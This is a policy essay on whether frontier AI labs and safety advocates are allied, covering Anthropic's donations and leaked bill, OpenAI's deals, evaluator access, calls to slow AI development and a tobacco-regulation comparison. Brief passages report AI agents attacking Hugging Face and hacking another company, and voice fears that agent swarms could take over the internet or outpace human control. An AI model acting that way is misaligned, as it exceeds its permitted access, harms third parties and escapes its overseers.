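At least until that summer, most of the nonprofit's money came from donors other than Anthropic. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others had a financial interest in AI.

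Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. He and five employees together gave it more than $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Unlike the company's gifts, these personal gifts could pay for election advertising.

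For two months, hardly anyone outside knew that Anthropic had restricted how its gift could be used. Most people assumed the money was for candidates, as in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In April, a spokesperson told Transformer that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company revealed this only after reporters asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic may therefore have set the limits as much because of campaign finance law as from any wish to stay out of elections. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state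 or local office.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt nonprofit that may take part in elections as long as this is not its primary activity. In practice, that usually means spending less than half its money on them. Issue advertising does not count towards the limit, but it can be hard to distinguish from election advertising. One of the group's advertisements said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told voters to call him and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards. Transformer pointed out that this might not count as political activity for tax purposes, because it did not directly tell anyone how to vote.

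Restricted money can also help with elections indirectly. If a nonprofit may spend almost half its budget on candidates, each dollar Anthropic gives for public education lets the nonprofit spend nearly a dollar of other donors' money on candidates. Those donors also no longer have to pay for the education. According to Earle, Public First Action passed money to election groups, including $3 million to a PAC backing Alex Bores. This doesn't suggest that the nonprofit broke Anthropic's conditions, but the conditions separate the company from the campaigns less than they seem to.

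In his December reply, Amodei said Anthropic had, among other things, funded forces to counter Leading the Future. This is an odd description of money that cannot be spent on elections, because Leading the Future is mainly an election group. It makes more sense if he was also thinking of the group's campaign for a federal override, which the nonprofit could oppose with issue advertising.

The gifts fit Yandle's cooperative mode. But the natural gas producers who paid the Sierra Club wanted expensive rules for a rival fuel, while the rules Anthropic is paying to promote would also bind Anthropic. Anthropic can profit from these rules only if they cost its competitors more or lead customers and governments to trust it more.

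### Funders, staff and family

Anthropic also has personal and financial ties to the safety movement. Many of its early staff and backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has long made preventing AI catastrophe a priority. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest sources of grants for AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that organisation, joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

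Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, uses connections of this kind to question the independence of groups that warn about AI. The charge deserves serious attention because a funder who has invested in Anthropic may gain if the groups he supports create difficulties for its rivals. But an early investor's grant does not come from the company, and he may have made it for the same reason he invested in a safety-minded lab.

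Ties like these make it easy for the two sides to exchange information and staff, but they are poor evidence of agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The ban would have applied to Anthropic's own research, regardless of who had helped found the institute.

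### The cost of the feud

Those who doubt Sacks's charge can point to how Anthropic has suffered for its conduct. Amodei wrote in December that parts of the government had been quite hostile to the company, partly because it pushed for legislation and was willing to fight. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Later that year, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after the company added more safeguards.

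Companies that hope to capture a regulator don't usually antagonise the people who would run it. But this argument has limits, because the quarrel with the Pentagon was about how the military could use the models, and it might have happened even if Anthropic had never supported a safety bill. A company can also misjudge how much a strategy will hurt it, or accept a few bad years in the hope of better ones. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

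Anthropic appears to have wanted to repair its relationship with the administration. Tom Brown, another co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown had not given to Republican candidates before, and that the change coincided with the company's efforts to win over the administration. These gifts had little to do with safety advocates and look more like a large company's usual effort to keep support in both parties.

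### Why advocates attack Anthropic

Part of the safety movement objects to Anthropic's core business of developing frontier AI. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside its San Francisco office and called on the company to stop the race towards superintelligence. No transparency law would have satisfied him, because such laws allow development to continue.

A related complaint is that Anthropic makes the AI race look respectable. The safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted in a debate that its employees were genuinely worried about AI, but called Anthropic "arguably the biggest offenders at tractability washing", meaning that it makes a dangerous problem seem manageable. He argued that if a lab that takes the danger so seriously still builds the technology, everyone else may feel free to build it too. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic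 reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also quotes his opponent in the debate, Rob Miles, who thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but believed it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs.

Advocates also object that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would not make the world safer. That may be true, but advocates had often cited the original promise as proof that a leading lab could bind itself. The change also strengthens the case for legislation, since a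 law could stop every lab at once.

### The leaked bill

The worst quarrel was over a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. By then, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had turned their discussion draft, which leading safety groups had already rejected, into a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

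Both bills required outside evaluators to assess labs' models and practices. Under Anthropic's version, the evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and "least bothersome audits available".

Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would have given no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would also have had to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that nothing in the bill required it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The bill also prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would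 probably make an order to block a model harder to get than it already was. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. The table lists the main provisions alongside Cimino's replies.

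| Issue | Leaked draft | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Will revise the wording and keep a role for states |
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves; no federal standards | States should be able to set standards for them |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must win in federal court | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but one that lets the power be used |
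| Threshold for catastrophic risk | Copied from California law | Probably time to reconsider it |

The override is the hardest part to defend, because Anthropic had said it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The draft would also have replaced Illinois's detailed rules on auditors, which Anthropic had supported, with almost none. But it went beyond the state laws in other ways, and Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research.

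*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Anthropic's promise to rewrite the bill. In December Amodei went further than Cimino, taking responsibility for the mistakes and agreeing that the override was too broad and that the text should not have looked like a complete bill. He said he had never read it because it was a quick attempt to turn existing proposals into legal language, not a serious effort to get a law passed. That is plausible but only partly reassuring, because the draft went to the offices working on legislation. Mowshowitz argued that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

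Amodei was less apologetic about involving the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never develop a rigorous process and may end up approving too much, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to be careful. This is a reasonable argument for making the agency give reasons, but it doesn't explain why a judge should weigh the harm from blocking a model and not the harm from releasing it.

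Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. If either is right, the draft shows self-interest, but it fits Sacks's theory poorly because it lacked the demanding auditors and strict federal standards that a company trying to shut out competitors would want.

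### Profit or conviction?

Albergotti, drawing on years of covering companies, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the dispute with Sacks was a real disagreement about the technology. Shapira, one of Anthropic's fiercest critics, also thought its staff were sincere. Amodei says that while working on SB 1047 he read public choice economics, the field that Yandle's theory comes from, to see whether the accusations of regulatory capture held up. He decided that capture does happen in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He also admitted that Anthropic is not free of bias.

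He dismisses the idea too quickly. Anthropic could gain from these laws in at least two ways. Its large rivals would have to pay for precautions it already takes, and customers would learn which labs are careful. Anthropic could gain in either way without crushing a startup, and without anyone at the company lying.

Yandle's model doesn't include sincerity because it is meant to explain why a law passes and lasts. A legislator counting support for the Illinois bill could count Anthropic whether Amodei wanted fewer catastrophes, more customers or both. But the model does depend on whether Anthropic gains from the law. If Anthropic backs a rule that leaves it worse off overall, it is another Baptist. Whether the company gains is still an open question because nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these laws cost or earn it.

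Motive matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do when the rules become expensive to follow. In his November essay, Amodei listed measures the company would support, and he repeated them in December. They include mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow down AI systems that improve their own successors, and a way to delay or block unsafe models. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. A company interested only in appearances would probably try to weaken these measures once Congress began drafting them. But even full support would not settle the question of motive, because a waiting period that binds every lab might benefit whichever one is ahead when it begins.

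The weak alliance claim is largely true of Anthropic in the states. Anthropic and the advocates both wanted SB 53 and SB 315, and by 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than California had given them. The claim is much less true in Congress, where Anthropic's first attempt at a bill would have overridden the same state laws on terms the advocates found worse than no bill.

The strong claim also holds, but more narrowly than Sacks's followers suggest. Anthropic has paid for a campaign that promotes safety rules, its leaders have given to the campaign's candidates, and some of its funders and staff come from the institutions that support safety groups. It also contributed ideas to at least one of the advocates' bills. But its money went to Public First Action, which was founded by one former member of Congress from each party. Other advocates have treated the company as an opponent. Reichstadter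 went on hunger strike outside its office, and Calvin publicly attacked its federal bill.

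## Where have labs and safety advocates acted together?

Reporters are more likely to cover a subpoena or a hunger strike than a grant or a shared office, so a history of public fights leaves out much of the cooperation between labs and advocates. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action got plenty of attention, but other cooperation got less, including some that involved OpenAI, which had subpoenaed its critics.

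### One sentence in 2023

Two weeks after his Senate testimony, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* with the heads of two rival labs, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The one-sentence statement says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton and Bengio, who later backed SB 1047. The organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction* that executives from Microsoft and Google had also signed, but "notably not Meta".

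The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition". Its members had agreed only that the danger was real, which falls short of the alliance critics allege. The center wanted to show how many experts took the danger seriously, and the lab chiefs' names made the warning much harder to dismiss. The lab chiefs, in turn, came across as candid about the risks of their own products, and there is no sign that any payment was involved.

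The statement did not propose a law, so it is not evidence for the weak claim. By August 2024, the center's political arm was sponsoring SB 1047, and OpenAI and Google were lobbying against it. The statement slightly supports the strong claim, because the lab chiefs lent a safety group their credibility.

### Grants to nonprofits

In December 2025, two months after the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits for work such as civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that $450,000 of the money went to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups. PICO belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition that had petitioned California's attorney general to halt the restructuring.

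PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The grant also came too late to buy off opposition to the restructuring, because the attorneys general had already made their decision. The hope of a grant may still have mattered earlier, since an advisory commission that OpenAI had set up that spring proposed the fund.

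The grants were too small to make many groups dependent on OpenAI. They averaged about $200,000 and totalled roughly 0.03 percent of the foundation's paper wealth. Don Howard, who runs another California grant maker, called the total "an embarrassingly small amount". OpenAI also started a $2 million programme for research on AI's harms, which some critics called "grantwashing". They feared that researchers who took the money would have a conflict of interest, and that the programme would discourage more independent work.

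The foundation clearly gave these groups money, but most of them do not campaign about catastrophic risk, so the grants provide little evidence about the strong claim and none about the weak one. That could change as the foundation spends the $25 billion it has pledged, part of which is for AI resilience. Most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, so a safety group that came to rely on its grants would have a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

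### Evaluators who need the labs' permission

Outside evaluators test AI models and examine how labs manage risk, and they can do little of this without the labs' help. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

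METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the missing material had mattered. Anthropic said it withheld the material to avoid helping other developers move faster, a reason many safety advocates would accept. But readers have to rely on METR's account of evidence that Anthropic chose to withhold.

In September Amodei promised evaluators much closer access, including offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI made the same commitment. The evaluators are supposed to check that a lab keeps its safety promises, and to report incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in several organisations, which would make it less dependent on any one evaluator's judgement and might make it harder to favour a lenient one. Amodei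 compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank with such a supervisor, however, a lab that volunteers access can withdraw it. Amodei wants governments to make this access compulsory for every frontier lab.

The arrangement gives the lab an outside opinion that the public may trust, and it gives the evaluator information it could not get anywhere else. Even an evaluator that takes no fee therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. This is real cooperation and partly supports the strong claim, although METR mainly does measurement, not campaigning. A law requiring embedded evaluators would also bring more work to organisations like METR, which would give them something of the bootlegger's interest in it.

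### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media campaigns to protect children from harmful media and technology. In 2025 it sponsored AB 1064, a California bill on children's use of AI chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, then filed a ballot initiative on the same issue, and OpenAI filed a competing one.

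CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's ballot initiative largely repeated existing law, whereas Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both initiatives, only the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the stricter rules, even if a majority of voters approved them, by winning more votes for its own initiative.

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into one California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the merged text, said it would make companies use technology to identify young users and stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them. It would also give parents more control and ban advertising targeted at children. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot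 measure* (2026) adds that companies would need a parent's consent to share a child's data. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* says independent auditors would look for risks to minors and report to the state's attorney general. California's legislators had dropped independent audits from SB 53 months earlier.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two other groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, thought the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. The measure's funding also drew suspicion. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee promoting rules on AI and child safety, and was its only funder as of April.

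Common Sense Media turned a rich opponent into an ally. OpenAI got rid of a stricter initiative and had a say in the rules it would have to follow. The US Chamber of Commerce joined the health reform talks for a similar reason, to avoid having the reforms written at its expense. It is less clear that OpenAI stood to gain an advantage over its competitors, as a bootlegger would.

The deal illustrates both claims, since a lab and a campaign group backed the same text and the lab provided the money. But Common Sense Media is a child-safety group, and its agreement with OpenAI is weak evidence about groups like Encode, which were asking for different rules. It is also unclear whether the measure reached the ballot. By September, the California legislature had returned to the subject and passed a bill on children's use of chatbots, which OpenAI endorsed that month.

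### The labs ask to slow down

The biggest move towards the advocates came in the autumn of 2026. In July, senior employees of several labs had signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In early September Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

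Days later, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He feared that AI, which had begun to help build its own successors, could improve faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

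Amodei's plan began with the embedded evaluators. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Advocates had called for a pause in 2023, but he wrote that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months.

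Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said the same day that they agreed. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had put aside years of feuding in nine hours. President Trump rejected the call and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

This was a large change for Google and xAI, which had not endorsed any of the state bills. But the four men had endorsed a goal without agreeing on the text of a law, so as evidence on the weak claim, their statements show only that the labs had moved closer to the advocates.

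The labs also had something to gain. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that sincerely wants to be careful would want coordination for that reason, but it would also suit a company that wanted to keep its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

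### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's lab, SpaceXAI, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers would get less for their money (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

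The plaintiffs objected to what their complaint called substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They did not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They traced the supposed agreement to the employees' statement in July. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounded much like a safety campaigner when he warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies controlled its safety.

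Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to help labs hold these talks, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". That charge fits OpenAI poorly, since Altman had said the company did not need to wait for one.

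The suit seems to rest mainly on public statements. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day may have made a deal or may simply agree, and their posts would look the same either way.

Even if the plaintiffs are right, the suit supports neither claim, because they describe a cartel of labs that wouldn't need safety advocates. It does show how labs could profit from a slowdown without a law that shuts out startups, since each could spend less on competing with the others.

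### Limits on capability

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs use perplexity as a shared measure of their progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Each lab would promise not to go below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt these common limits individually, possibly in part to avoid antitrust trouble.

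Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but labs would need adequate safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Brockman, who had funded a super PAC that fought AI safety legislation, was now asking for limits that no state law imposes.

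A few hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay sets back only Anthropic and gives its competitors six weeks. That is hard to explain as bootlegging, though six weeks is a short time and a reputation for caution has some value to a company selling shares.

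Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure, which labs rarely share, and said he was eager to collaborate. But he thought the measure had serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. It is also easy to game and could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning.

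Two rival labs cooperated here, and neither money nor an advocacy group seems to have been involved. This supports neither claim yet, but the weak claim would be much stronger if the labs and the advocates backed a law containing such limits.

### How safety advocates responded

Some advocates welcomed parts of the labs' plans but doubted that they went far enough. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined the federal law he wanted. It would let states go further in most areas, and companies that obeyed it could still be sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. Because they agreed on what a law should contain, this supports the weak claim for Anthropic better than any call to slow down does.

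Mowshowitz was much less impressed by Amodei's belief that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by leading it and setting an example. He thought Anthropic's best practices were still "woefully inadequate" and that by racing to the front it pushed other labs to race too. Amodei also repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, a position well short of the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute had proposed.

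Other sympathisers began working on the details. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted to limit how much computing power labs use to make AI more capable, and tried to define which work should count towards the limit. A lab could use its remaining computing power for safety research. But they did not treat the labs as trusted partners. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their research to get around it, and they preferred counting too much work as capabilities research to counting too little. Mowshowitz, Westover and Sheffield were writing as individuals, and the organisations that campaign for a pause may see things differently.

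## Can labs and advocates fight in public and still form a coalition?

Some defenders of the safety movement think the fights settle the matter. While the California legislature was debating SB 1047, opponents often said that the big AI companies were behind it. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a trade association's list of the bill's critics, includes one who called it "a play for regulatory capture". Then OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Astral Codex Ten enjoyed watching them prove those critics "exactly wrong". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

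1. If the frontier labs were allied with safety advocates, they would support the advocates' bills.
2. Most of the labs fought the advocates' most important bill.
3. So most of the labs are not allied with the advocates.

Astral Codex Ten also expressed hope that the fight would change minds on the left. Some socialists had accused safety advocates of serving tech companies by exaggerating how powerful AI was, but now the advocates were fighting those companies. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* makes a similar case.

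The argument is valid, so a critic who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. It is true that most labs fought the bill, though not all in the same way. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a list of lobbying positions posted on the forum LessWrong, records Google's formal position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta's as only "Concerns". It counts Anthropic as neutral on the final bill, whereas Astral Codex Ten counts it as a supporter. Most of the disagreement, though, is about whether allies would have behaved differently.

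### Do the partners have to get along?

Defenders of Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers model can answer that the two groups never had to like each other, and that hostility might even help them. An essay on the economics website Econlib argues that the usual account of the model leaves out emotion, which both groups need in order to succeed.

In a comment published by Econlib (2016), a reader adds that Baptists may care more about a ban if they feel they are fighting the wicked people who sell alcohol, not only those who drink it. A politician can also vote more comfortably for a law that helps a company when campaigners are attacking that company.

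This reply works for the subpoenas, the exit agreements and the hunger strike, but not for SB 1047, because OpenAI asked California not to pass the bill the advocates had written.

What is known of the labs' lobbying elsewhere suggests that they play down their opposition to regulation rather than exaggerate it. According to *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the relevant part of the EU's AI Act but seem to have avoided opposing it in public. This is evidence against the suspicion, which a determined critic might hold, that the labs opposed the bill for show and secretly hoped it would pass.

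### Is opposition a way of bargaining?

A company that expects a law to pass may attack the first draft to get a better one. The R Street Institute gives this as one reason for regulatory capture, since firms fear costlier rules if they stay out of the process. On this view, the fight over SB 1047 began a negotiation that led to the labs' later support for SB 53 and SB 315.

Google's "Oppose Unless Amended" position was, on its face, an offer to negotiate, and Anthropic bargained openly. But OpenAI named no amendment in its letter that would have won its support, and California legislators could not have met its demand for federal rules by redrafting the bill.

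A company that negotiates successfully over a bill is not necessarily a bootlegger. R Street distinguishes two motives, heading off harsh rules and burdening competitors, and thinks the second is probably more important. A company that only wants to head off harsh rules would still prefer no law, whereas a bootlegger wants the law. The two are hard to tell apart while a bill is moving, because both ask for amendments. They are easier to tell apart once the bill has died and the company can have no law if it wants.

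After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the labs that had opposed it could have proposed a strict law that suited them. Instead, according to the LessWrong list, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when Congress was offering no comparable federal duties. They seem to have preferred fewer rules. OpenAI's request in August 2026 for a stricter SB 53 seems more like a sign that it wanted a law, but by then its models had hacked another company and it had other reasons to ask.

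### Could other companies be the bootleggers?

A defender of the model could concede that OpenAI, Google and Meta weren't the bootleggers and look for one among the companies that liked SB 1047, perhaps Musk's xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who was Musk's safety adviser at xAI, also founded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. It also reports that he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents called the stake a conflict of interest.

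This is a closer link between a sponsor of the bill and a frontier lab than any known link to OpenAI, and it is some evidence for the strong alliance claim in xAI's case. A profit motive is harder to find, because xAI would have had to obey the law too, and established labs can usually bear a fixed cost more easily than a young lab trying to catch up. For the reasons already given, Anthropic is a better candidate for a lab that stood to profit, although its gains haven't been measured either.

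A coalition that includes only one company would still fit the model, but critics who fall back on this version are making a much narrower claim than R Street, which warned about incumbents as a group using safety rules to hold off competition.

Critics also need a way to identify the bootlegger that doesn't depend on its support for the bill. Otherwise every company that endorses a safety law is a bootlegger by definition. A fair test would use the bill's text to work out who stands to gain, and then check what that company did. The critics' theory failed this test on SB 1047, because OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though they should have gained if it discouraged free models.

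### Is defeating a bill also capture?

Other critics would say that companies capture regulators mostly by weakening rules, so all this looks for capture in the wrong place. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 methods that companies and friendly governments use, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common arguments that accompanied these methods were both for fewer rules. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent.

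The percentages describe news coverage more than company behaviour. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters, mostly from the months around three international AI summits, and the other 25 came from the researchers' own collection. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article had identified exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100. The researchers say the study cannot show whether the companies' behaviour changed any law. Still, its findings are consistent with the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

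The labs that helped defeat SB 1047 may well have been trying to capture the regulator. But that explanation contradicts the claim that labs and safety advocates are allied, because it implies that the advocates were resisting capture.

The two accusations can be combined. Labs could defeat the strict bills and then endorse mild ones to look responsible, while the advocates' support makes a weak law respectable. Birhane and colleagues include "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, among their 27 methods. This combined charge deserves to be taken seriously because some health researchers said much the same about a law that a tobacco company and its opponents had both supported.

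### The tobacco law of 2009

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Soon afterward, Philip Morris announced that it wanted to be regulated.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone use about 3,000 internal papers, which the company had to release after settling with the states, to explain why it supported FDA regulation. Philip Morris was worried about its reputation. In a poll it commissioned in 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned of this support. The company also thought that some law was inevitable and that the Republicans then running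 Congress would write a milder one.

The company bargained hard to deny the FDA the authority to remove all nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste unpleasant, and to keep a federal provision that protected it from some lawsuits under state law. When a senator's staff drafted a bill without that provision, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

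Philip Morris also hid how much it liked particular bills. In 2001 an executive told The Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with a bill in the House, but its public relations firm seems to have been preparing talking points for the bill's author. Philip Morris even found other tobacco companies' opposition useful. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that this opposition would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". UCSF's summary of the research, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), adds that the company planned to divide the health groups.

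The leading health groups criticised the 2001 House bill, partly because it protected the taste of cigarettes. In 2004, the groups and Philip Morris backed the same bill for the first time. When a Philip Morris executive then said the company had "partnered" with the groups, they wrote to demand that it stop using the word.

That bill failed, and by 2009, when Congress considered a new one, the industry had split. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) reports that Philip Morris, with about half the US market, strongly supported the new bill, as did the leading health groups. R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard, with about 38 percent between them, opposed it. They seem to have feared that limits on advertising would make it hard to win customers from Philip Morris. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* says such limits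 would hardly hurt Marlboro but would crush smaller brands. Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* quotes a Reynolds spokesman who called FDA regulation "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades".

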